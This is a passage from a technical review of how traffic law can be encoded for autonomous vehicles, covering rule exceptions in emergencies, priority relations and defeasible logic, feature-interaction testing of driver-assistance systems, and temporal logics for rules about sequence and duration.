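People put up with some law-breaking by human drivers. Gerdes and Thornton find the idea of programming it into a car more unsettling, though they note that Google had set up its cars to exceed the speed limit on command. Gerdes later worked with engineers at Ford on the question of when a car may break a traffic rule, and D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, give their answer. The car owes a duty of care to every road user. It may set aside a traffic rule only if:

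- this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision;
- no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision;
- the car predicts greater harm from obeying the rule;
- the manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.

In all other cases the car follows explicit rules, even those that human drivers routinely ignore. Where the traffic code needs interpretation, the car may choose a reading that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable. For instance, if the code allows drivers to cross the centre line to get around an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction.

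D'Amato and colleagues base this on American law, which already recognises necessity as a defence. In a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code." A Texas court has held that drivers commit no offence if they prudently leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist.

To apply the principles, the planner uses three nested envelopes around the car. Other road users inside the outermost one, the ride-comfort envelope, may force the car to brake or steer uncomfortably. The duty-of-care envelope is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user. The collision envelope covers contact plus a margin for sensor error. Only a predicted breach of the collision envelope can justify breaking a rule. In the cyclist example, a car at the centre line still has 1.3 m to spare and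 is not about to hit anyone, so it would stay on its own side, whereas the planner with weights of 100 and 10 would cross.

D'Amato and colleagues consider a case where a pedestrian steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for a self-driving car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car swerves across the line and then returns. If another car is coming, the self-driving car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and may hit the pedestrian. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes explains that the car should try to resolve the conflict with the person who caused it, without involving anyone else. He also doubts that software could reliably predict who would be hurt more in a crash.

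The fourth condition protects the oncoming driver's safety envelope, so it can forbid a swerve that would bring the two cars too close even if they wouldn't touch. The car would then hit a pedestrian to avoid a near miss. How often that could happen depends on the size of the envelope. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that a very cautious envelope could rule out feasible escapes, and they consider the RSS following distance considerably larger than the law requires.

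The second of the four conditions is unusual for an if-then rule. "No lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision" is a claim about every trajectory available to the car, so the planner has to search through them before it can determine whether the rule applies. A plain conditional about the present scene could express this only if another part of the software had already done the search and supplied the result.

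The proposal also helps little with the case of the car behind the stalled van. D'Amato and colleagues designed it for conflicts between the duty of care and the traffic code, or between duties to different people. Here, R1 and R2 both come from the code and no collision is imminent, so the designer has to check the code to find out which provision takes precedence.

### Breaking a rule for lesser reasons

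Most of the reasons people have for bending traffic rules are less urgent than avoiding an imminent collision. Reed and colleagues looked at responses to a Law Commission of England and Wales consultation with 178 respondents. Some opposed any speeding by automated vehicles. They argued that a tolerated excess would become the new limit, and that a vehicle should not begin a manoeuvre that needs extra speed. Others would allow speeding to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives, perhaps for no more than 5 or 10 seconds.

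Opinion on mounting the pavement depended on the purpose. A majority accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, although the Highway Code advises drivers against this. Only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving.

Reed and colleagues conclude that adding more exceptions will not solve the problem. They want legislators to adopt an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of how good or bad different kinds of driving are. Legislators would write it after public deliberation and revise it regularly, and the car would choose the action that scores best. Elected officials would then at least be answerable for the weights. But Reed and colleagues concede that nobody has supplied such a function. The respondents would also still disagree, now about how much gridlock justifies driving on a pavement.

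In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a milder case to 18 experts. An automated vehicle is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. There is a double yellow line and the opposite lane is empty. Only one expert said the car should stay behind the cyclist, and that expert was also the only one with a background in automated vehicle law. Several others thought it should overtake. In general, the experts put safety first and treated compliance with the law as conditional.

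Under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues, the lone expert is right, because the line is explicit and nobody is about to collide. However, the interviews are weak evidence that the principles are too strict. The sample was small, and the interviewers mainly asked what would happen next, so the experts who said what the car should do were volunteering an opinion. For rule-writers, it matters more that experts on both sides gave safety as a reason. Some would follow the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while others would overtake to avoid disrupting traffic. This complicates Hooker and Kim's second premise, because "safety" cannot be turned into a usable conditional rule until someone specifies which facts make which action safer.

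In *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, Wright argues instead that ethical opinion should not settle such questions at all. Following Kant, Wright separates duties of right, which the state may enforce, from duties of ethics, which it may not, and holds that machines should follow duties of right. When two strict legal duties conflict, the state cannot fairly enforce either until a public authority revises one of them. For example, a town might require drivers to stop at stop signs, forbid stopping in front of military bases, and then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Which duty the town changes matters less than that it changes one, and different places may choose differently.

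This explains well why a car company should not settle conflicts of law privately, but it gives the car little guidance in the meantime. Wright accepts that, strictly as a matter of law, whoever faces an unresolved conflict may settle it in any way. Wright also notes that a machine could not plead necessity because it is not a person. That is a problem for D'Amato and colleagues if they expect the defence to cover the car, though its programmers might still raise the defence.

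### When every option harms someone

The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for Germany's transport minister, contains 20 rules, several of which concern crashes that the car can no longer prevent. Rule 7 is close to a conditional: if damage to property or animals would prevent injury to people, the car must accept the damage. The car must therefore hit an empty parked car if that would spare a pedestrian. It is hard to tell from the principles of D'Amato and colleagues whether the car may do this. They count any collision as harm, whatever its severity. One passage keeps "objects" as well as road users out of the duty-of-care envelope, but another mentions only "actors".

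Rule 9 prohibits any choice between victims based on personal features such as age or gender. In a large online experiment that Wright discusses, most participants wanted a car with failed brakes to spare the young over the old and women over men, so a car that followed majority opinion would break this rule. Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The rule does not define the boundary between the two, which a programmer would need to know.

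The Commission declines to give a rule for true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. Under rule 8, designers cannot clearly standardise these decisions or program them to be ethically unquestionable, because they depend on the particular situation and on unpredictable behaviour by the people involved. The Commission compares the car with a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several, which is unlawful but not necessarily culpable. A court makes that judgement afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and it is hard to turn into a general rule written in advance. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) credits the report with paving the way for Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act and describes that law's approach to dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

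The Commission's main answer is to prevent dilemmas. Rule 5 requires designers to make cars that drive defensively and anticipate critical situations. According to D'Amato and colleagues, Prakken goes further and questions whether designers need to consider crash dilemmas at all. He argues that traffic law and ethics both aim at safety and efficiency, so their demands almost always coincide, and that case law already settles many apparent conflicts, such as running a red light to get an injured person to hospital. On this view, designing cars to anticipate danger does far more good than developing a theory of whom to hit.

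That seems right about priorities, but the problem remains because even a perfect car will sometimes crash. Goodall describes a car waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car can't escape, however early it detects the truck. Gerdes makes a related point about RSS, which has no explicit rule for unavoidable collisions. A car running RSS will still do something in the last second, and if nobody designed that behaviour, it will result from rules written for other purposes.

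## Exceptions and priorities between rules

Conflicts between traffic rules seldom involve a choice between lives, and the law already settles many of the everyday ones. Some articles make exceptions to others, and a few exist only to set priorities among the rest. A car that uses these articles must be able to withdraw a conclusion when new information shows that an exception applies.

### When a new fact cancels a conclusion

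Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Suppose the car behind the stalled van has detected only a solid centre line. R1 implies that it must not cross. The car then detects an officer waving it across, and R3 implies that it must cross. The earlier conclusion still stands, and the two contradict each other.

RoTRA is a program that advises autonomous cars on the UK Highway Code. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) analysed all 307 rules in the Code by hand and wrote rules for autonomous cars in Prolog. Each Prolog rule lists the beliefs that trigger it, such as seriously reduced visibility, and the resulting actions, such as turning on the headlights, labelled "must" or "should". A rule applies when the car holds every belief on its list, so an extra belief can make more rules apply but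 can't stop any from applying, unless the car also changes from the "standard" to the "emergency" context.

Collenette and colleagues noticed that the Code implicitly ranks police officers above temporary signs, temporary signs above permanent ones, and permanent signs above everyday rules. They did not build this ranking into RoTRA. The program also doesn't check whether the actions it returns conflict, so the car has to detect and resolve any conflicts.

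A defeasible rule's conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. If R1 is defeasible and R3 is stronger, the car drops "do not cross" when it sees the officer. Defeasible rules also let a car act on incomplete information. In an example from *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019), a self-driving car provisionally treats a speed as permitted if it has no information to the contrary.

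Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues apply one such system, defeasible deontic logic, to Australian traffic rules. Their paper appears in a volume edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. The defeasible part of the logic has five components:

- Facts describe the situation.
- Strict rules have no exceptions. A motorbike is a vehicle, for instance.
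- Defeasible rules hold by default. A motorbike may "edge filter", which means riding along the edge of the road past slow traffic.
- Defeaters block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. If the rider lacks the right licence, the car's software can no longer conclude that the motorbike may edge filter.
- A priority relation states which of two conflicting rules wins.

Suppose another defeasible rule says that vehicles may not edge filter. A motorbike is a vehicle, so both rules apply to it, and nothing follows until somebody ranks them. If the motorbike rule ranks higher, the motorbike may edge filter. (Bhuiyan and colleagues print the opposite result, apparently by mistake.)

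When two rules conflict and neither ranks higher, the logic yields neither conclusion. This avoids a contradiction, but unless a ranking is supplied, the car behind the van has no guidance on whether to cross the line.

### How the law ranks its own rules

Lawyers use general principles to resolve conflicts between rules. *Lex specialis* gives a specific rule priority over a general one, and *lex superior* gives a higher law priority over a lower one. Traffic codes add their own rankings, typically putting an officer's directions above lights and signs.

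Prakken finds all of these in Dutch law, where most driving rules are in a set of regulations (the RVV) that ranks below the Road Traffic Act (the WVW).

| Conflict | What prevails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign and general traffic rule | the sign | Article 63 RVV |
| Temporary sign and permanent sign | the temporary sign | Article 63a RVV |
| Two different speed limits | the lower limit | Article 63b RVV |
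| Traffic light and sign about giving way | the light | Article 64 RVV |
| Officer's instruction and sign or rule | the instruction | Article 84 RVV |
| Giving way to traffic from the right and giving way to trams | giving way to trams | specific over general |
| Any rule in the regulations and the ban on causing danger or obstruction | the ban | higher law over lower |
| Duty to give way during special manoeuvres, such as reversing, and other rules on giving way | the duty during special manoeuvres | Supreme Court, 2002 |

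A car that obeys the lower speed limit obeys both limits, so the speed-limit article does not really settle a norm conflict. The Supreme Court's ruling is more revealing because it shows that the principles in the legislation had left a conflict unresolved. A programmer working in 2001 could have encoded every article correctly and still not known which duty took priority.

Specificity is easy to apply when one rule covers every case that another covers. Every motorway traffic jam is on a public road, so a rule about motorway jams is more specific than a rule about public roads. The Dutch drafters deliberately separated general rules from exceptions, which helps. An officer's order to stop in the middle of a junction is harder, because one article forbids drivers to block junctions and another requires them to obey officers. Neither rule is a special case of the other, since officers also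 give instructions elsewhere and most cars at junctions have no officer in front of them, so only Article 84 resolves the conflict.

### Keeping right, traffic jams and police instructions

Prakken illustrates the method with three articles of the RVV. Article 3(1) requires drivers to keep right as far as possible, Article 13 lifts that duty in motorway traffic jams, and Article 82(1) requires drivers to obey authorised officials. In slightly shortened form, his version with priorities is:

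```
3(1):   on a public road        =>  must keep to the rightmost lane
13:     in a motorway jam       =>  need not keep to the rightmost lane
82(1):  an official signals X   =>  must do X

82(1) outranks 3(1) and 13      (Article 84)
13 outranks 3(1)                (specific over general)
```

A new fact can reverse a conclusion by making a higher-priority rule apply. On an open motorway, only rule 3(1) applies, and the car must keep right. When a jam forms, rule 13 also applies and takes priority, so the car may choose its lane. If an officer then directs all traffic into the rightmost lane, rule 82(1) overrides rule 13 and the car must keep right again.

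Prakken then removes the priorities by giving the rules explicit exception clauses. He calls this compilation:

```
3(1):   on a public road, and no exception to 3(1)
                                =>  must keep to the rightmost lane
13:     in a motorway jam, and no exception to 13
                                =>  need not keep to the rightmost lane
82(1):  an official signals X   =>  must do X

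E1:  in a motorway jam          =>  exception to 3(1)
E2:  an official signals not to keep to the rightmost lane
                                =>  exception to 3(1)
E3:  an official signals not to keep to the rightmost lane
                                =>  exception to 13
```

The last step, predicate completion, closes each list of exceptions. For 3(1), it states that there is an exception *if and only if* the car is in a motorway jam, an official signals not to keep right, or another listed exception holds. The software needs the "only if" to establish that there is no exception, and the programmer needs it to substitute the list into the rule. If these two exceptions are the only ones, Article 3(1) becomes a plain conditional with a deontic label: "if the car is on a public road and not in a motorway jam, and no official is signalling it to leave the rightmost lane, it must keep to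 that lane."

Compilation also helps engineers trace behaviour to the law. Suppose a designer wants the car to choose the fastest-moving lane in a jam. When the rules use priorities, Article 13 alone cannot justify this policy, because an officer's instruction may override the article. After compilation, the designer needs to check only Article 13 and its completed list of exceptions.

The compiled version as printed misses a case. E3 covers only an official who tells drivers *not* to keep right. When an official directs a traffic jam into the rightmost lane, 82(1) requires the car to keep right, but no exception to 13 applies, so the software also derives that the car need not keep right. The version with priorities handles this correctly, because 82(1) has priority over 13 whatever X is. Prakken offers the example only as a sketch and allows for further exceptions, but the gap is a good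 argument for his proposal that a program, rather than a person, should do the compiling.

### Ranking R1 to R4

In the stalled-van example, R1 and R4 can each clash with R2 and R3, which makes four pairs to rank.

R3 outranks R1, since officers' instructions take precedence over signs and rules. Whether R2 outranks R1 depends on the country. Suppose it does here, because the local code lets drivers cross a solid line to make way for an ambulance. R4 should still outrank R2, because pulling out in front of an oncoming vehicle causes danger, and the Dutch ban on causing danger overrides the ordinary traffic rules.

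R3 and R4 are harder to rank. The Dutch duty to obey officers is in the Road Traffic Act as well as the regulations, so it has the same rank as the ban on causing danger. Neither rule is clearly more specific. A designer would presumably put R4 first, since a head-on crash is worse than disobeying an officer who may not have seen the other vehicle. That seems right, but it doesn't follow from the principles in the table.

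With those four rankings, all nine conflicting situations have an answer. The car crosses in the three without an oncoming vehicle and stays where it is in the other six. In compiled form, the rules are:

```
R1:  solid line, no emergency vehicle behind, no officer signalling
                                  =>  do not cross
R2:  emergency vehicle behind, no oncoming vehicle too close
                                  =>  make way
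R3:  officer signalling, no oncoming vehicle too close
                                  =>  follow the signal
R4:  oncoming vehicle too close   =>  do not enter its lane
```

This works only because the officer in the example is waving the car across. If the officer instead signals the car to turn off its headlights, the compiled R1 no longer applies, and nothing forbids the car from crossing the line. The exception should have been "no officer signalling *to cross*". A priority relation avoids this problem because turning off the headlights doesn't conflict with staying behind the line, so R1 remains in force. An officer who signals the car to stay put creates a conflict between R2 and R3, which needs a fifth ranking.

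Neither version represents how serious it is to violate the overridden rule. R2 has the same priority over R1 whether the car crosses the line by 20 centimetres or drives on the wrong side for 200 metres.

### Whether priorities add anything new

If a program can turn priorities into conditions, the car may not need a richer logic. That supports Prakken's view that if-then rules with deontic labels are enough for the Dutch regulations.

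The point holds beyond Dutch law. Any set of defeasible rules with a priority relation and a finite number of yes-or-no conditions can be rewritten as plain if-then rules that give the same verdicts in every situation. Each combination of conditions gets its own rule, which describes that combination completely in its if-part and states what the original rules require in its then-part. For exceptions and priorities of this kind, defeasible logic therefore has no more expressive power than plain conditionals, so the second premise of the argument under test is false.

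This proof has two limits. One is that Article 82(1) covers any instruction X, but a table can only list the instructions that somebody has thought of. A rule language with variables, such as Prolog, removes this limit.

More seriously, the table assumes the car knows whether each condition holds. The compiled R1 has "no officer signalling" as a condition, so it gives no answer if the software has not determined whether an officer is signalling. A defeasible R1 still forbids crossing until the car learns of an exception. Engineers can get the same effect by having the perception software report "no officer" whenever it hasn't detected one, but this hides the default in the perception code, where a lawyer checking the traffic rules would not see it.

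### The cost of doing without priorities

Defeasible logic can state rules and their exceptions much more briefly than a complete table of every combination of conditions. The table doubles in length with each yes-or-no condition and reaches 1,048,576 rows at 20 conditions. An exception clause mentions only the conditions that matter to one rule, although somebody still has to find out which rules need exceptions.

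Westhofen and colleagues, who formalised part of the German road traffic code, describe a test for conflicting rules in the same workshop volume. The rules "if *a*, then *b*" and "if *c*, then *d*" conflict if *a* and *c* can hold together but *b* and *d* cannot. A set of 100 rules has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to test. Most pairs are harmless, such as a rule on fog lights and a rule on U-turns, and a program can test them if the conditions are precise enough.

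Checking rules in pairs doesn't find every conflict. Suppose a car must leave a cyclist 1.5 metres of space, must not cross the centre line, and must not hold up traffic by following the cyclist. On a narrow road it can obey any two of these rules but not all three, so it has to squeeze past, cross the line, or stay behind. A set of 100 rules has 161,700 groups of three to check.

People still have to search for conflicts between rules when they use a priority relation, because they can only rank the conflicts they know about. But they can make those rankings general. For example, "officers outrank signs and rules" settles every conflict between an officer and a sign, including those nobody has listed. Neither priorities nor written exceptions will handle a case where nobody foresaw the need for an exception.

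Explicit exceptions and priorities differ most when the law changes. For example, a city might gain the power to order vehicles off a street by radio during an emergency, with these orders overriding all other rules. If 100 existing rules used explicit exceptions, an engineer would have to check each one and might have to edit them all. With priorities, the engineer would add the new rule and one statement that it outranks the rest.

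Prakken's proposal keeps most of the benefits of both versions. Lawyers and engineers would maintain the short version with priorities, and a program would recompile it for the car after each change. The people who write and check the rules need the richer formalism more than the car does. He cites Delgrande and Schaub (2000) as evidence that automatic translation is feasible. Their method translates rules with priorities into standard default logic, which is still a logic of defeasible rules, so a further step such as predicate completion is needed to finish the translation.

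### Overtaking in Queensland

Bhuiyan and colleagues applied defeasible deontic logic to Queensland's overtaking rules, which they chose because these have many conditions and exceptions. Under rule 140, a driver must not overtake unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. The researchers encoded this rule as a prohibition with no conditions, a permission that applies when both requirements are met, and a statement that the permission outranks the prohibition.

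A programmer could write the same content as the plain rule "if the view is not clear or overtaking is not safe, do not overtake." The two versions differ only when the software hasn't determined whether the view is clear. The defeasible version then forbids overtaking, while the plain rule doesn't apply until the software establishes that the view is obstructed.

Rule 141 bans overtaking on the left. Its encoding has one general prohibition and seven permissions, which cover cyclists, multi-lane roads, vehicles turning right, vehicles making U-turns, stationary vehicles and two kinds of filtering by motorbikes. This structure is easy to compare with the legislation, and doing so reveals a mistake in the exception for stationary vehicles. The law lets drivers pass a stationary vehicle on the left if they can do so safely, but the encoded exception reuses a condition from the multi-lane case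 and requires that they can pass safely *in a marked lane*. A car could not use this exception to pass a stalled van on a street without lane markings.

To test the formalisation, Bhuiyan and colleagues designed eight overtaking scenarios with five manoeuvres each. In every scenario, two manoeuvres were clearly legal or illegal and three were borderline, with values such as the distance between vehicles set close to the threshold. The software, ordinary drivers and domain experts all assessed the 40 manoeuvres.

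| | Agreement on whether the manoeuvre was legal | Agreement on the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 84% | 86% |
| Borderline cases | about 59% | about 59% |

Bhuiyan and colleagues call these results promising and take the low agreement in borderline cases as evidence that those cases really were borderline. That is plausible, but the figures measure agreement with people, not legal accuracy. As they acknowledge, only the courts can interpret the rules authoritatively, so the study had no definitive answers to check against. When drivers disagreed with the software about a clear case, either could have been wrong.

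The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the car needed a defeasible logic. It didn't compare the defeasible encoding with a plain one, and a plain version compiled correctly from it would have given the same answers on the same facts. The borderline cases mostly tested the software's thresholds for terms such as "safe distance". Setting those thresholds is a separate problem from ranking rules.

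### Adapting a British car for American roads

Priorities can also help designers who must deal with more than one legal system. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, consider a car that complies with UK rules and is to be sold in the United States. They compare eight pairs of rules and give each requirement two numbers. The first identifies the jurisdiction, with 1 for the UK and 2 for the US. The second gives the requirement's legal force, with 4 for mandatory or prohibited, 3 for desirable, 2 for recommended and 1 for permitted.

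Two of the pairs produce conflicts. The UK requires driving on the left and the US on the right. Both requirements have force 4, so the target country's rule takes priority and the car drives on the right. The UK also prohibits turning at a red light (force 4), while the US permits it in some circumstances (force 1). The stronger rule takes priority, so the car waits at red lights in the US too.

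The ranking gives an acceptable result here, although the two norms arguably didn't conflict, because a permission can't be violated and a car that never turns on red complies with both rules. A bigger problem is that British traffic law has no force in the United States, so the numbers really rank design requirements. Yu and colleagues choose to compare legal force before jurisdiction. If a designer compared jurisdiction first, the American permission would take priority and the car could turn on red. So even when every rule is labelled correctly, somebody has to decide which ranking to apply first.

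Yu and colleagues leave that decision to the designer and describe three policies. "Minimal adjustment" adopts the higher-priority rules and otherwise keeps the original design. "Maximum consistency" follows the highest-priority jurisdiction completely. "Caution first" keeps every requirement from either country that doesn't cause a conflict. Under the last policy, for example, the car would keep the front number plate that the UK requires, even in American states that don't require one.

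These policies make the designer's reasoning easy to follow, and the numbers show why one rule took priority over another. But the study is a worked example with eight pairs of rules, and it doesn't test a vehicle or show that designers reach better decisions with the system. For driving rules alone, Sartor and Wyner's separate module for each country would be simpler, because British rules would never be active on an American road. The numerical labels are more useful for physical features such as number plates and energy-absorbing bonnets, which a car can't change at a border.

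### Functions that fail together

Driver-assistance software already contains long lists of simple if-then rules that set priorities. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues studied two self-driving systems from the Luxembourg company IEE in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (2018). Both systems combined cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Each function sent its own commands to the brakes, accelerator or steering, and an integration component decided which to follow when they clashed. The two systems used different integration rules.

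Some of these conflicts have an obvious answer. If cruise control accelerates to follow the car ahead while a pedestrian steps into the road, pedestrian protection should take priority. In others, the right priority depends on the situation. At a light about to turn red, traffic-sign recognition should take priority if the car can stop safely, and cruise control should if it can't. Whether the car can stop safely depends on speed, distance, the weather and the car behind.

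The study counted a feature interaction failure when the complete system broke a safety requirement in a test, but the function responsible for that requirement passed the same test when run alone. IEE's engineers had already written rules to resolve the conflicts they knew about. A search program then varied the positions and speeds of the cars and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog to find situations where one function overrode another unsafely. Over 20 runs of 12 hours each, it found an average of 5.9 failures in one system and 7.2 in the other. The researchers showed four of the failures to the engineers, who confirmed that the failures were real and new to them.

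Simpler searches did much worse. One aimed only to execute every branch of the integration rules, a common standard in software testing. It reached every branch in every run but found an average of 0.4 failures in one system and 1.8 in the other. As the stalled-van example suggested, testing that each rule works is a poor way to find out whether the rules work together.

In *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2020) repaired such failures in two driving systems. Each system had 204 integration rules, which the software checked in a fixed order, so a rule's place in the list determined its priority. Engineers supplied nine tests for one system, four of which failed, and seven for the other, two of which failed.

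In one failure, a car followed a faster vehicle towards a speed-limit sign. The rule that activated cruise control came before the rule that activated traffic-sign recognition, so the car kept up with the vehicle ahead and ignored the limit. A repair program called ARIEL swapped the two rules and made traffic-sign recognition take over at a greater distance from the sign. ARIEL could reorder rules and change their thresholds and comparison operators, but it couldn't add new rules. It repaired all six failures in each of 20 runs, taking an average of five hours for one system and 11 hours for the other.

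Three of the six failures came from wrong thresholds or operators alone, two from the wrong rule order, and one from both. When asked for their own solutions, the engineers nearly always proposed adding a rule for the specific situation that had failed. After seeing ARIEL's repairs, they agreed that it was better to avoid new rules where possible, because a long list is hard to maintain and additions can introduce new faults. They also said they could not have found these repairs by hand.

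"Repaired" here means that the systems passed all their tests. Those tests executed every branch of the integration rules, but the 2018 results show that tests can do this and still miss interaction failures.

Both studies suggest that interacting rules are hard to manage, but they don't show that conditionals can't represent the interaction, since the repaired rules were also conditionals. A defeasible logic might have revealed some of the ordering faults earlier, because it draws no conclusion from two conflicting rules until somebody ranks them. An ordered list always gives one rule priority, even if nobody considered which should come first. A defeasible logic would not have helped with a wrong ranking that an engineer had chosen deliberately, or with the three failures caused only by a wrong threshold or operator.

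## Rules about sequence and duration

A car could apply most of the rules discussed so far by sensing its current surroundings. Other traffic rules depend on what happened earlier or on how long something has lasted.

### What the present scene leaves out

Two cars cross the line at a stop sign at walking pace, and the junction is clear for both. One of them broke the law because it didn't stop at the line first, as the other did. A description of the scene at the moment of crossing would be the same for both cars.

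The same problem comes up elsewhere. A driver ten metres behind another car on a motorway may have driven up too close, or the other car may have just cut in. A car stuck in the middle of a junction may have entered when its exit was blocked, or entered lawfully before the vehicle ahead broke down. A car yielding to a pedestrian has to wait until the pedestrian is across, even if a passing van hides them for a second.

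A plain if-then rule tests only facts about the present, so it gives the same verdict whenever those facts are the same. No list of such rules, however long, can distinguish the two cars at the stop sign. Exceptions and priorities are different, because a long enough list could reproduce every verdict. The second premise of the argument under test is therefore true for rules without memory.

### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

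Temporal logic is a language for stating requirements on sequences of events. It treats a drive as a trace, a series of scenes at regular intervals, each with a list of the statements that are true in it. The basic version is linear temporal logic (LTL), and the table explains its main operators in words. The last two refer to earlier scenes and are common in traffic rules.

| Operator | True at a given moment if |
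|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| p until q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |
| next p | p holds at the next moment |
| once p | p holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| p since q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every moment after that |

Rules in this notation are still conditionals. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) gives all its rules the form "always (premise => conclusion)" and adds exceptions to the premise with "not" in front. The new operators go inside the premise or the conclusion. For example, a single scene cannot show a car passing on the right, so the rule against it describes a sequence. The car is behind another vehicle until it is to that vehicle's right, and then stays on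 the right until it is in front.

"Until" is easy to misuse because "p until q" doesn't require p if q already holds. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, quote an earlier LTL version of the Highway Code's rule 171 on stop signs. It requires the car to stop until there is a safe gap, and the gap must last until the car enters. If the junction is empty when the car arrives, the gap is already there, so the car can satisfy the formula without stopping, even though the Code requires it to stop.

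Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so "eventually[0, 3 s] p" means that p holds within the next three seconds. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues use such a limit in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Their rule requires a safe distance from the vehicle ahead unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. Once those three seconds have passed, the following car must have restored the safe distance, no matter which car made the gap too small.

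### Writing out two rules

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalise the German stop-sign rule. In words, their formula is:

```
always ( crossing the stop line, and a stop sign applies,
         and no traffic light is working
         => once ( always[0, 3 s] ( line just ahead, and standing still )))
```

The innermost part describes standing still for three seconds with the line no more than a metre ahead. "Once" requires such a period to have begun earlier. Since the line must be ahead throughout, the vehicle must complete all three seconds before crossing it. The length of the stop is a parameter the researchers chose.

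"Once" has no time limit here, so it reaches back to the start of the trace. On a longer drive, a proper stop at the first stop sign would also satisfy the rule at every later one. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each scenario contains only one junction. The rule could instead require that the line has been just ahead *since* a three-second stop, so that a stop at an earlier line would not count.

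R1, the ban on crossing a solid centre line, needs an exception for passing a stalled vehicle. The obvious first attempt adds a condition:

```
always ( solid line, and no stalled vehicle ahead  =>  not over the line )
```

This fails halfway through the manoeuvre. Once the car draws level with the van, the van is no longer ahead, and the car is suddenly on the wrong side of the line without an excuse. Adding "or alongside" helps, but the car also needs a moment to steer back, and it should not take too long about it. A better version is:

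```
always ( solid line, and over the line
         => over the line since[0, 4 s]
            ( a stalled vehicle was ahead or alongside ))
```

The car may now be over the line while the stalled vehicle is ahead or alongside, and for up to four seconds afterwards. If a van drives off while the car is still waiting behind it, the exception lapses under "since" because the car was not yet over the line.

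Two terms still need definitions. "Ahead" has to mean something like "within 20 metres", or the car could drive down the wrong side of the road towards a van in the distance. "Stalled" needs a duration, because a van that stopped two seconds ago may only be waiting in a queue. A designer could define "stalled" as "has not moved once in the last 30 seconds", but the car would then have to wait behind a van it had only just noticed. These numbers are illustrative, and temporal logic doesn't help to choose them.

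### How far a car is from breaking a rule

LTL and MTL formulas are either true or false. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to measured quantities such as speed, and also gives a margin of satisfaction, which is positive when the car obeys the rule and negative when the car breaks it.

The rule "always (speed at most 13.9 m/s)" sets a limit of about 50 km/h. If a car records speeds of 12, 13 and 14.5 m/s, its margins below the limit are 1.9, 0.9 and −0.6 m/s. "Always" takes the smallest margin, −0.6, which means the car broke the rule by 0.6 m/s at its worst moment. "Eventually" would take the largest, 1.9, because the car would need to meet the limit only once. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign.

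Manas and colleagues consider the margin useful for requirements such as a "sufficient" distance, where a planner should do more than barely meet the requirement. But because the margin for an "always" rule depends only on the worst value, a car that exceeds the speed limit by 0.6 m/s for an instant gets the same margin as one that does so for an hour.

### Describing space at junctions

LTL can express "wait until there is a safe gap", but it treats "there is a safe gap" as a single statement that another part of the software has to supply. Schwammberger and Alves use a spatial logic to build such statements from simpler ones. Each car has a reservation, which is the road space it occupies, and may have a claim, which is the space it plans to use next. A claim works rather like a turn signal. Other basic terms describe free road and the segments inside a junction.

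An operator called "chop" places stretches of road end to end. A car is approaching a junction if its view contains, in order, its own reservation, free road shorter than some distance d, and a junction segment. A second chop operator compares neighbouring lanes.

This makes explicit which piece of road must be free and how long it must be, although somebody still has to set the length. The road model has no pavements, so Schwammberger and Alves treat pedestrians at a crossing as static objects that are either present or absent, and can't describe someone walking towards the kerb.

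### Doing the same with a state machine

An engineer could object that the stop-sign rule needs only a finite-state machine, and that the machine still uses if-then rules to switch between modes. The car starts in a mode called "not yet stopped". If it stops at the line, it switches to "standing" and starts a timer. If it moves before the timer reaches three seconds, it returns to "not yet stopped". Otherwise, it switches to "free to go".

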